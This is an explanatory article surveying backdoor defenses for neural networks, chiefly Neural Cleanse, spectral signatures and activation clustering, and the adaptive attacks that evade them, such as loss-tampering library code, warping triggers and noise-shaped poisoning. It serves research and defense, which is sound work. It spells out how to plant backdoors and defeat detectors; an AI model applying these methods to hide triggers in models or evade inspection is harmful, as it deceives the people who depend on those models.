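# How backdoor defenses have fared against adaptive attacks

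## What is a backdoor defense, and when does it count as defeated?

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its user expects. Backdoor defenses try to find, block or remove this behavior. Researchers described the first backdoor attacks on neural networks in 2017 and published the first defenses a year later. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 183 defense papers, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences.

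Veldanda and Garg (2020) observed in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* that attackers had circumvented most early defenses soon after publication. But "circumvented" can refer to several different events, some of which don't disprove the defense's original claim. Distinguishing them requires a few definitions.

### A white square on a traffic sign

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), trained a backdoored neural network to sort small photographs of German road signs into 43 classes. Before training, they added a trigger, a white square four pixels by four, to the bottom right corner of some of the training images (10% to 20% of them, across their experiments) and changed the labels of those images to a single class. That class is the target label, the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. Suppose it is the 80 km/h speed limit. The network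 learns to recognize stop signs as usual, but it also learns to classify images with the white square as 80 km/h signs, because every training image with the square has that label.

The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output, was 97.40%. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without a trigger, was 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for a network that Wang and colleagues trained the same way on untouched data. A buyer who tests the model on ordinary photographs would see a difference of a third of a percentage point and have no reason for suspicion.

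The method comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which tested it on handwritten digits and then on US traffic signs. The traffic-sign triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The networks backdoored with these triggers classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs, respectively, as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user might have noticed by checking each class separately. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

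BadNets is the standard static attack, meaning an attack designed without regard to the defense it is tested against. It came out before there were defenses to adapt to. According to Abad and colleagues, BadNets and a variant that blends the trigger into the whole image are still the two attacks that defense papers use most.

In both examples the trigger works on any sign. An attacker can also plant a source-specific backdoor, whose trigger works only on inputs from certain classes. To do so, the attacker adds the white square to images of other signs as well but leaves their labels correct, so the network learns to respond to the square on a stop sign and ignore it elsewhere. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) noted in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that most defenses are ineffective against this kind of backdoor.

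### What the attacker controls and what the defender holds

Attackers differ mainly in how much of the training they control. A data-only attacker can only alter some training examples, for instance by planting images on websites in the hope that a company will collect them. A weaker data-only attacker cannot choose the labels, because another party assigns them. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls these clean-label attacks more realistic and notes that they typically need more poisoned examples.

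A training-control attacker trains the model, or controls its training objective, and hands over the result. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, a user sends a network design to an outside trainer, receives the finished weights, and accepts them if accuracy on a private test set reaches an agreed level. The trainer cannot change the design but may do anything else, including poisoning the data, changing the learning rate, adding terms to the training objective, and setting weights by hand. Ordinary training is not necessary. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, describes a method that edits a language model's weights directly, using 15 examples and their poisoned counterparts, and often reaches success rates near 100%.

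BadNets needs little of this power. A data-only attacker can stamp images and change labels, so researchers test BadNets against defenses built for either situation.

The defenses a defender can use depend on what they have access to. This may be the training data, the finished model, a small set of clean examples with correct labels, the inputs that arrive once the model is in use, or some combination of these.

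| Kind of defense | What the defender needs | What it produces | Well-known examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter training data | The training set, and usually a model trained on it | A list of examples to discard before retraining | Spectral signatures, activation clustering |
| Inspect a model | The finished model, usually with some clean examples | A verdict on the model, sometimes with a guess at the trigger | Neural Cleanse, ABS, MNTD |
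| Screen inputs | The running model, incoming inputs, some clean examples | A decision to accept or reject each input | STRIP |
| Repair a model | The finished model and some clean examples | An altered model | Fine-pruning |

The categories overlap in practice. Wang and colleagues, for example, used the triggers they recovered both to detect backdoors and to repair models. A defender who runs the training can also change the training procedure, and a third of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed take this approach. Nearly 60% start from a finished model.

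Whether a defense is useful depends on what the attacker controls. Filtering training data makes sense against an attacker who can only tamper with that data, but it offers little against one who trains the model, because they can withhold the data or supply a clean dataset that the model wasn't trained on.

### Counting the errors

A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of poisoned or backdoored items it misses. The items are training images for a filter, whole models for an inspector and single inputs for a screen, so a 5% error rate means something different in each case.

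A filter can catch most of the poisoned images and still leave enough for the attack to work. The traffic-sign training set has 35,288 images. If the attacker poisoned a tenth of them and the filter caught 95% of those, about 176 would remain, or roughly half a percent of the filtered set. When Abad and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, the attacks still succeeded 66.8% of the time on average against BadExpert, one of the tested defenses. A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a filter stopped the attack, and testing this requires retraining on the filtered data and measuring the attack success rate again.

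Model inspection more often suffers from false alarms. Suppose an inspector misclassifies 5% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. If half of 1,000 models have backdoors, it raises 475 correct alarms and 25 false ones. If only ten have backdoors, it raises nine or ten correct alarms and about 50 false ones. False positives were a major problem in the US program even though its test sets were close to the first case, with backdoors in roughly half of 19,264 models. Reese and colleagues give two reasons. A badly trained model that keeps confusing two classes looks much like a backdoored one. So does a clean model with an adversarial example, which is an input altered to fool an already trained network, because a small patch changes the answer whether it is an adversarial example or a backdoor trigger.

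Most detectors output a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold the user picks. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more clean items. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes performance over all thresholds, with 1 meaning perfect ranking and 0.5 meaning guessing. It does not measure whether the defender could have found a good threshold beforehand.

Repairs need a different measure, because a repair that wrecks the model also stops the attack. The US program combined both effects in a score it named fidelity:

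fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × (clean accuracy after ÷ clean accuracy before)

A repair that took the traffic-sign model from 97.4% attack success to 10%, and from 96.5% clean accuracy to 90%, would score about 0.84. A repair that left 16% attack success and didn't reduce clean accuracy would get the same score. Because such different results can share a score, evaluations need to report attack success and clean accuracy alongside it.

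### Why every defense can in principle be evaded

Suppose a defender looks at the poisoned traffic-sign data knowing nothing about the attack. Red octagons appear with the label "stop", and white squares in the corner appear with the label "80". Nothing in the data shows that the octagon is a legitimate feature and the square is a planted one. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting backdoored examples is ill-defined without assumptions, so every defense must depend on an assumption about the data or the attack. The designer may assume, for example, that the trigger is small or that it overrides everything else in the image.

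Defenses often rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in a network's latent space. To define this space, one can split the network into a first part H, which turns an image x into a list of numbers H(x), and a second part C, which turns those numbers into a class. The list H(x), usually taken near the last layer, is the image's latent representation. The network classifies both a stop sign with a white square and a real 80 sign as "80", but it relies on different features for each, so their latent representations may well differ. Where latent separability holds, a defender can find the poisoned group with ordinary statistics for outliers.

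An attacker who knows what a defense assumes can try to break that assumption, so it makes sense to examine the assumption when judging the defense. Success against BadNets is weak evidence by itself, since BadNets may satisfy the assumption only because it wasn't designed to break it.

### Three kinds of failure

A threat model states the conditions under which a designer claims that a defense works, including what the attacker can do, what the attacker knows, and what kinds of trigger the attacker may use. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defense to try to evade it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defenses against adversarial examples, adds that the attacker starts after the designers have completely specified the defense, and that only the threat model limits what the attacker may do.

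**An adaptive attack inside the threat model** directly refutes a defense's claim. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) first confirmed that latent separability holds for a diverse set of existing poisoning attacks. They then designed poisoned data that breaks it, using only the ability to supply training examples, which defenses that rely on it already assume the attacker has. Adaptive tests by a defense's own designers do not settle whether it holds. In the neighboring field of adversarial examples, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defenses whose designers had attempted such tests, as reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

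**An attack outside the threat model** shows where a defense stops working. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) assumes that the attacker controls training. The attacker trains a second network to detect from the latent representation whether an image carries the trigger, while the main network learns to prevent that detection. Clean and triggered representations should then follow nearly the same distribution. This undermines any method that compares the two, but a designer who claimed protection only against poisoned data did not claim that the defense would withstand this attack.

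*Obfuscated Gradients* asks anyone who evaluates a defense under a different threat model to say so, because the defense's original claims still stand. Veldanda and Garg are stricter. They argue that a defense is incomplete unless it faces the broadest possible class of attacks, since attackers choose their triggers and goals freely. The first standard is right for judging whether a paper's claim was true, and the second for deciding whether to rely on the defense. Even under the first standard, a designer can narrow a claim only so far, because *Obfuscated Gradients* rules out threat models with unrealistic constraints. Assuming that the attacker has never heard of a published defense would be one such constraint.

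**An ordinary attack in a changed setup** can get past a defense without any special design. Qiu and colleagues used a trigger of the kind Neural Cleanse was built to find, one that covered 3.5% of the image and worked on every class, and changed only the network and the dataset. Neural Cleanse separated the clean model from the backdoored one in only one of eight combinations. This is in some ways worse for a user than an adaptive attack, because the designers' assumption can fail without a skilled attacker.

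### What counts as evidence

An evasion result means little without a baseline showing that the defense worked before the attacker adapted. The tester should show that the defense catches a static attack, such as BadNets, at a stated false positive rate with the same implementation, dataset and network. Otherwise, the adaptive attack may have evaded detection only because the defense was implemented incorrectly or never worked in that setup.

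Veldanda and Garg's comparison shows why a baseline is useful and how easy it is to get one wrong. Neural Cleanse cut the success of a Post-it trigger on traffic signs from 99.82% to 12.39%, which shows that their copy of the defense worked. Against a trigger that required a yellow triangle and a red square together, success fell only from 99.9% to 99.82%, even though they had told the defense the target label. But the second experiment used a different dataset, so the change of trigger may not explain the whole difference. They were more careful about scope, recording "out of scope" rather than a failure when a competing defense needed to know the trigger's size and location and the attack fixed neither.

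The adaptive attack must also produce a backdoor that works. An attacker can evade almost any detector by planting a backdoor so weak that it seldom fires, so a fair report gives attack success and clean accuracy both with and without the defense. Abad and colleagues found that many papers omit the attack success rate without the defense.

An evaluator who uses an attack outside the threat model has to name the extra power it gives the attacker and argue that real attackers could have it. An evaluator who reports a failure in a changed setup has to show that the new setup still falls within the designers' claim, and should reproduce the original result first. A single run is weak evidence in either case. When Abad and colleagues repeated the same BadNets experiment ten times, clean accuracy stayed steady for most defenses, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them.

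## How does Neural Cleanse search for triggers, and how was it evaded?

Neural Cleanse inspects a trained model using only clean images, and the defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like. Wang and colleagues designed it for someone who gets a model from an outside trainer or downloads one that a third party may have altered, so its threat model includes attackers who control training. They assumed that the trigger is small, that it works on inputs of every class, and that most labels have no backdoor. Attackers have violated each of these three assumptions, and some have evaded Neural Cleanse without violating any of them.

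### Looking for a shortcut

Making a clean traffic-sign model classify every image as an 80 km/h sign requires repainting a large part of the image, because the same change must work on stop signs, yield signs and all the others. In the backdoored model, a white square of 16 pixels is enough. If a trigger makes a model assign the same label to all inputs, the smallest change that does so can't be larger than the trigger. Wang and colleagues expected the smallest change for a label without a backdoor to be much larger.

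Neural Cleanse searches for this smallest change separately for each label t. It describes a candidate trigger with a pattern Δ, which holds a color for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel. Where the mask is 0, the original image x stays as it is. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and values in between blend the two. The search looks for the m and Δ that minimize, over the clean images,

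loss(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ·|m|

The network f doesn't change during the search. The loss is low when the network assigns the altered images to t. The second term penalizes large masks. Here |m| is the sum of the mask values, which for a mask of zeros and ones is the number of pixels it covers, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the candidate trigger sent more than 99% of the clean images to t. The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small adjustment to the mask and pattern that lowers the total fastest.

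Every classifier has some mask for every label, so finding one proves nothing. What matters is whether one label's mask is much smaller than the rest. Neural Cleanse measures this with the anomaly index:

anomaly index = |mask size − median mask size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between the mask sizes and their median. A few extreme values barely affect it. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a label when its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median mask size.

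Suppose a model has ten labels with mask sizes 12, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 97.5 and the MAD is 12.5, so the denominator is about 18.5. The label with the mask of 12 lies 85.5 below the median and has an index of about 4.6. If the attacker raises that mask to 75, the index falls to about 1.2, even though the target label still has the smallest mask. Any mask size above about 60 would have brought the index below the detection threshold of 2.

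The attacker could also leave the mask size of 12 unchanged and plant backdoors for four more labels. If the mask sizes are then 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120, the median is 60, the MAD is 45.5, and the label with the mask of 12 has an index of only 0.7. On a model with two labels, both always have an index of 0.67, however small one of the masks is.

### Six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Four had BadNets backdoors and recognized handwritten digits, German traffic signs, and faces from the YouTube Face and PubFig datasets. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack with triggers designed to excite particular neurons. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean models were below 2.

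In the YouTube Face model, which has 1,283 labels, Neural Cleanse also flagged 23 clean labels alongside the real target. Chance could explain this number, since about 29 clean labels would fall below the cutoff if the mask sizes followed a normal distribution. But the clean version of the same model had no label with an anomaly index above 2, so chance may not be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues considered these false alarms harmless because the flagged labels are easier to attack and repairing them lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The false alarms still make it harder for a user to tell which label the attacker targeted.

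The recovered triggers also show that Neural Cleanse finds patterns the network has learned to respond to, which may differ from the trigger the attacker used. For the traffic signs, the search returned a mask of size 14.7 in the same corner as the original 16-pixel square. In the two models from the earlier attack, it found different patterns in a different part of the image. Their masks had sizes of 311 and 574, while the real triggers covered 3,481 and 3,598 pixels. These networks had learned to respond to many patterns besides the attacker's, and the search found a smaller one.

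### The designers' own attempts to break it

Wang and colleagues tried five harder variants of the attack. When they replaced the white square with a square of randomly colored pixels, they still detected the backdoor in all four models.

Larger triggers and backdoors for several labels did cause failures. On traffic signs, the index fell below 2 once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, because the target label's mask had become as large as the others. Detection also failed once more than eight labels had their own backdoors. The limits varied with the task:

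| Task | Number of labels | Largest trigger detected, as a share of the image | Most backdoored labels detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 18% | 3 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 19% | 8 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 39% | 375 |

The limit on trigger size may still matter even though a person can easily notice a big patch, because Wang and colleagues warned that there might be ways to make a trigger large without making it obvious. When many labels had backdoors, the comparison between labels failed, but the search still recovered the right trigger for every backdoored label, and a person could have recognized the recovered patterns.

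In the fourth variant, each of nine white squares in different positions triggered the same label. One run of Neural Cleanse found only one of them. After three rounds of finding a trigger and retraining the model to ignore it, each square produced that label less than 5% of the time.

The last variant was a source-specific backdoor, whose trigger works only on images from certain classes. The standard search isn't designed to find such triggers because it looks for a mask that works on all images. Wang and colleagues changed it to search each pair of source and target labels separately, and it detected a source-specific backdoor in a digit model. This change multiplies the computation by the number of labels. The standard search took 5.2 hours on YouTube Face, or 1.3 hours when unpromising searches were stopped early.

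*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) provided an early outside test of these limits. One of its triggers was a string of text hidden in the least significant bits of the pixel values, where people can't see it. Three others were patterns optimized to be small or faint. When these three worked on images of every class, Neural Cleanse still flagged the correct target label each time, with at most one false alarm.

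Li and colleagues evaded Neural Cleanse by changing which classes the backdoor involved. When they restricted each of the four triggers to one source class, Neural Cleanse flagged two or three labels in every model but never the real target. These alarms would still have alerted a defender, but they may have had nothing to do with the backdoor, because the comparison included no clean model. The evidence is clearer for their other approach, which gave each of the 43 traffic-sign labels its own trigger. The highest anomaly index in any of the four models was 1.80, so Neural Cleanse flagged nothing, while average attack success was between 91% and 99.8%. The study mostly confirmed known limits, since Wang and colleagues had already reported both weaknesses.

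### Training the model to resist the search

The most direct challenge to Neural Cleanse came from an attack that kept a small trigger, a single target label and a backdoor that worked on every class. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) imagined an attacker who slips malicious code into a machine-learning library, which the victim then uses to train a model on their own trusted data. The code changes how the program computes the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The attack is "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined three popular libraries and found that their tests checked only the shape of the loss, not its value.

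This attacker has less power than the outside trainer in Wang and colleagues' threat model, so a defense that withstands that trainer should also withstand this attacker. But people who train on their own data might not think to run the defense.

The malicious code combines three goals:

total loss = α₀ × ordinary loss + α₁ × backdoor loss + α₂ × evasion loss

The ordinary loss rewards correct answers on clean images, and the backdoor loss rewards the target label on triggered ones. To compute the evasion loss, the code runs Neural Cleanse's own search on the partly trained model, then penalizes the model for mislabeling images altered with the resulting mask. The model gradually learns to resist the masks the defense would find while still responding to the attacker's trigger. The attacker can't adjust the weights on the three losses by hand, so the code calculates them during training with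 a standard method for balancing conflicting goals.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a nine-pixel trigger that made the model label images "hen". Neural Cleanse clearly identified the small trigger when the model was trained without the evasion loss. With the evasion loss, Neural Cleanse found a mask larger than the one for a model with no backdoor. The backdoor still worked on 99.94% of triggered images, and accuracy on the main task fell by 0.9 percentage points to 68.2%.

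This shows that the evasion is possible and takes little effort, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared the mask sizes of individual models and did not compute the anomaly index over all 1,000 labels. But Neural Cleanse only flags unusually small masks, so it seems unable to flag a target label whose mask is larger than in a clean model.

The nine-pixel trigger still sent almost every image to "hen", so Wang and colleagues were right that a very small change with this effect must exist. But their defense also relies on gradient descent to find that change. Gradient descent only follows the slope from wherever it starts, and the attacker had removed the slopes that led to the trigger.

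Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggested defending the training process instead. Their attack adds steps to the loss computation, so they proposed checking each training step against a trusted, signed record of the expected computations. This can help a company that trains its own models, but not a buyer who receives only the finished network.

### Triggers that no single patch can reproduce

Other attackers avoided creating a small universal patch that Neural Cleanse could find. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, assumed an attacker who controls training. They trained a second network to generate a different trigger for each image. They also trained the model on correctly labeled images carrying triggers made for other images, which taught it to ignore those mismatched triggers.

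Nguyen and Tran's attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images in all three of their tests, which used handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The backdoored models were as accurate on clean images as normal models. When a trigger made for one image was put on another, the models still gave the correct label between 88% and 97% of the time. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the backdoored models. The attack is less convenient than printing one sticker, because the attacker has to run the generator on each image. Nguyen and Tran also acknowledged that the triggers looked unnatural.

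Their next attack, *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), addressed the trigger's appearance by warping the whole image very slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched. The warp is the same for every image, but no single mask and pattern can reproduce it, because the change in each pixel depends on the surrounding image. The attack succeeded at least 98.8% of the time on all four datasets. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the models, and on digits and CIFAR-10 the backdoored models had lower anomaly indices than the clean ones.

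Nguyen and Tran also asked 40 people to sort genuine traffic signs from altered ones after explaining how each attack worked. They were wrong 28% of the time with the bent images and at most 7.7% of the time with images from four earlier attacks. This partly answers the objection that a large trigger is easy to see.

Both attacks needed extra training examples as well as an unusual trigger to evade Neural Cleanse. When Nguyen and Tran left out the training examples with mismatched triggers, the generator's triggers worked on any image, and Neural Cleanse caught the model with an anomaly index of 9.43. Neural Cleanse also caught the bending attack at first, because the network had learned to recognize tiny pixel artifacts left by the bending, which a mask of scattered dots could imitate. Nguyen and Tran fixed this by adding training images with *other* random bends and their correct labels,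 so that only the chosen bend activated the backdoor. An evaluator who tests an unusual trigger without such extra training could easily conclude that Neural Cleanse defends against it.

These two attacks refute the original claim less directly than Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack does, because Wang and colleagues had described a trigger as one pattern that the attacker lays over any image, and neither attack uses that kind of trigger. But a buyer can't make attackers use such triggers, so later researchers widened the search.

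### How later methods widened the search

Trigger inversion methods reconstruct a trigger from the model itself. TABOR, published in 2019, kept Neural Cleanse's basic approach and added penalties to handle triggers of different shapes and positions. These penalties did not help when the trigger was a bend in the whole image. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) tested TABOR on equal numbers of clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 models, and it classified only 50% of them correctly, no better than guessing.

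Their own method, FeatureRE, searches for triggers by their effect on the network's internal activations. They had noticed that images with the trigger pushed a small group of these activations to nearly the same values, whatever else was in the image. FeatureRE looks for a transformation of the image that has this effect. The transformation is itself a small neural network, so it can bend or recolor an image as well as add a patch. To avoid meaningless results, they required the transformed image to resemble the original and limited the number of activations involved.

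FeatureRE also drops the comparison between labels. It reports a backdoor if the recovered trigger succeeds more than 80% of the time, so an attacker can't hide a backdoor by infecting many labels. In a test with a backdoor that sent every class to the next one, it classified 18 of 20 models correctly. Its accuracy averaged 93% across the main tests. On CIFAR-10 models, it was 93% for the bending attack and 95% for input-dependent triggers. It needed only ten clean images per class.

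Wang, Mei and colleagues then attacked FeatureRE themselves. They added a penalty during training that mixed the trigger's activations with those of ordinary features. Detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 98% to 65%, on a test where guessing would get about 50%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%, and attack success fell from almost 100% to 93.7%. They argued that a network can't mix the two kinds of features without such losses. If so, attackers can evade FeatureRE only with a model that a buyer might reject for poor accuracy. One attack by FeatureRE's designers is weak evidence for this, since a more skilled attacker might evade it with smaller losses.

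A year later, *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) generalized the approach to triggers that an attacker defines in other ways, for example by changing the frequencies that make up an image. It searches for the mask, the pattern and the type of transformation together. According to Reese and colleagues, the triggers it recovered succeeded 95.6% of the time on average across eight attacks and nine network designs.

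That figure measures how well the recovered triggers work, not how often backdoors are detected. Inversion can also produce highly effective triggers for clean models. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports a test of Neural Cleanse on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The recovered triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time on the clean model and on all four backdoored ones.

### Making the trigger hard to reach

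*Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) examined why gradient descent had been so successful at finding triggers, since inversion methods had won nine of 11 rounds in the US program's detection competition. For ten existing attacks, the paper measured how much a trigger could change before it stopped working. Neural Cleanse generally did better against attacks whose triggers tolerated larger changes, and this tolerance accounted for about 60% of the variation in its performance. A tolerant trigger has many near-copies that also work, and these guide the search towards it from farther away than the few working near-copies of an intolerant trigger can.

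An attacker can teach the model to respond only to close matches of the trigger by adding correctly labeled training images that contain slightly noisy copies of it. This resembles the extra training in the bending attack, but it works with any trigger, and the attacker doesn't need to control training. Zhu and colleagues used it to strengthen existing attacks, which then evaded Neural Cleanse, TABOR and two other inversion methods, K-Arm and Pixel. The added images did not make the backdoors easier to find by analyzing the model's weights.

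In one respect, this is a more serious problem for Neural Cleanse than the blind attack, because an attacker who controls only the training data can do it. But the attacker can reduce the trigger's noise tolerance only so far. Zhu and colleagues noted that if a trigger tolerates too little noise, a defender can disable it by adding noise to the training data.

### Results since 2025

Neural Cleanse still catches some new attacks. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attacker who plants a backdoor while compressing a model, by choosing which numbers to round up and which down. Neural Cleanse easily detected most of these models, while three other detectors, including a newer inversion method, did poorly. Neural Cleanse also failed when the attacker designed the trigger with the defense in mind.

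Newer inversion methods handle large triggers better. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) presents one that was more than 95% accurate even when the trigger covered the entire image. But most labels in such tests are clean, so a method can score well on accuracy while missing many backdoors. The share of backdoored labels found is more informative, and for this method it was above 83% in the hardest cases.

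*Checkerboard* (2026) reports that a faint pattern across the whole image evaded Neural Cleanse without changing any labels in the training data. The anomaly index was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on a set of ImageNet photographs. The paper argues that penalizing mask size steers the search toward small, concentrated patches. That explanation is incomplete, because Neural Cleanse caught Li and colleagues' faint, scattered patterns in 2019. The pattern in *Checkerboard* also evaded DeBackdoor, a 2025 detector that searches without gradients. The best trigger DeBackdoor found for the real target label worked on no more than 7% of images, below the 90% it needs to raise an alarm.

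An attacker can also accept a less reliable backdoor. Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that works on nearly every image, and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) exploits this by lowering the attack success rate. Neural Cleanse flagged the target label when the backdoor was reliable but could not tell the less reliable version from a clean model. The less reliable trigger fails more often, but this may matter little to an attacker who can try again.

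*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) proves that if a certain computational problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can detect the traces that its attack leaves in the model. The proof covers Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE, UNICORN and any future inversion method that runs in a reasonable time.

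## How do spectral signatures and activation clustering find poisoned examples, and how did control of training defeat them?

Spectral signatures and activation clustering, two defenses from November 2018, filter the training data, whereas Neural Cleanse inspects a finished model. Both filtering methods rely on latent separability, the tendency of a network to represent poisoned and clean examples differently. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the latent representation of every training example, and looks within each class for a group whose representations differ from the rest.

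*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) assumes an attacker who can corrupt the data and knows the user's network design and training algorithm, but doesn't train the model. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also assumes the attacker has no control over training or the final model.

### Scoring examples along one direction

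Suppose the images labeled "80" include real 80 km/h signs and some stop signs with a white square. A trained network's representations are more useful than pixels for finding the stop signs. Pixels vary widely even among ordinary photographs of the same sign, whereas training strengthens whatever internal signal the square produces, because the square alone is enough to predict "80".

Spectral signatures handles each label separately. It averages the representations H(x) of all examples with that label and subtracts the average, h̄, from each. It then finds the direction v along which the centered representations vary most, known as the top singular vector, and gives each example an outlier score:

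score(x) = ((H(x) − h̄) · v)²

The product inside the outer brackets is an example's distance from the class average along v, and squaring it gives the same score to examples equally far from the average on either side. The defender assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, removes one and a half times that many of the highest-scoring examples from each class, and trains a new network on the rest.

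In an invented class of ten examples, a network describes each example with two numbers. Eight examples are clean, four at (±1, ±2) and four at (±1, ±1). The other two are poisoned and lie at (10, 1) and (10, −1). The class average is (2, 0), and the examples vary most in the horizontal direction because the poisoned pair is so far to the right. Each example's score is its squared horizontal distance from the average, so the poisoned examples each score (10 − 2)² = 64, while the clean ones score 1 or 9. A defender who expects two poisoned examples removes the three with the highest scores, including both poisoned examples and one clean one.

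Now suppose the attacker moves the poisoned pair to (0, 1) and (0, −1), among the clean examples. The average becomes (0, 0), and the direction of greatest variation becomes vertical. The poisoned examples score 1, but four of the clean ones score 4, so the filter removes three clean examples and keeps both poisoned ones.

Tran and colleagues proved how far apart the groups have to be for the method to work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half. Let μ_D and μ_W be the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The top direction separates the groups if

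‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here "separates" means that, for some cutoff along v, less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples fall short of it. The proof relies on mixing the two groups adding variance of ε(1 − ε)‖μ_D − μ_W‖² along the line between their averages. When this added variance is large compared with σ², the direction of greatest variation must point roughly along that line. In the invented class, the squared distance starts at 100, above the bound of 6 × 2.5 / 0.2 = 75, so the condition holds until the attacker moves the poisoned pair.

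The rarer the poison, the wider the gap between the averages must be. It must be about 7.7σ when 10% of the examples are poisoned and about 11σ when 5% are. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to optimize the constants. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a network will produce such a gap. Only experiments can show whether it does, and an attacker can try to change the gap.

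On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabeled images to one target class, each with a small mark such as a single colored pixel. The trained network then gave the target label to between 74% and almost 100% of test images with the mark. In most runs, the filter removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images, and after retraining the mark worked about as rarely as on a clean network. In the worst run, which also had the least reliable backdoor, 57 of 250 poisoned images survived, and the retrained network gave the target label to 2.0% of marked images, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. The filter generally missed more images when the backdoor was less reliable, which fits the idea that a strong backdoor needs a strong internal signal.

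The method also worked on a more varied class. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and added mislabeled cars, the filter removed every poisoned car.

### Splitting each class in two

Activation clustering looks for two groups instead of one unusual direction. Chen and colleagues took the activations of the last hidden layer and sorted them by label. They reduced each example to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which rewrites the data as a few signals that are as statistically independent as possible. They then divided each class into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method.

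K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues' preferred test, exclusionary reclassification, trains a new network without the suspect cluster and asks it to classify that cluster. If the cluster contains stop signs with white squares, the new network has never learned the square's meaning and should recognize them as stop signs. The test computes

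score = l / p

where l is the number of examples that the new network assigns to their given label and p is the number it assigns to the most common other class. A score below 1 indicates poison. Across ten classes, the poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and the clean ones at least 3.54.

Two other tests take less compute because they avoid the retraining. One compares the sizes of the two clusters. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half (70/30 at worst), while in a poisoned class the smaller cluster's share usually matched the share of examples that were poisoned. The other test uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples lie to their own cluster than to the other. It was less reliable. For example, a class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

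With 10% of each class poisoned, activation clustering separated poisoned handwritten digits from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on raw pixels. It made no mistakes on US traffic signs with a Post-it trigger, or on film reviews with a made-up signature at the end as the trigger. It also worked when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. They suggested that a network has to learn to tell the source class from the target class, but does not need to learn differences within a class.

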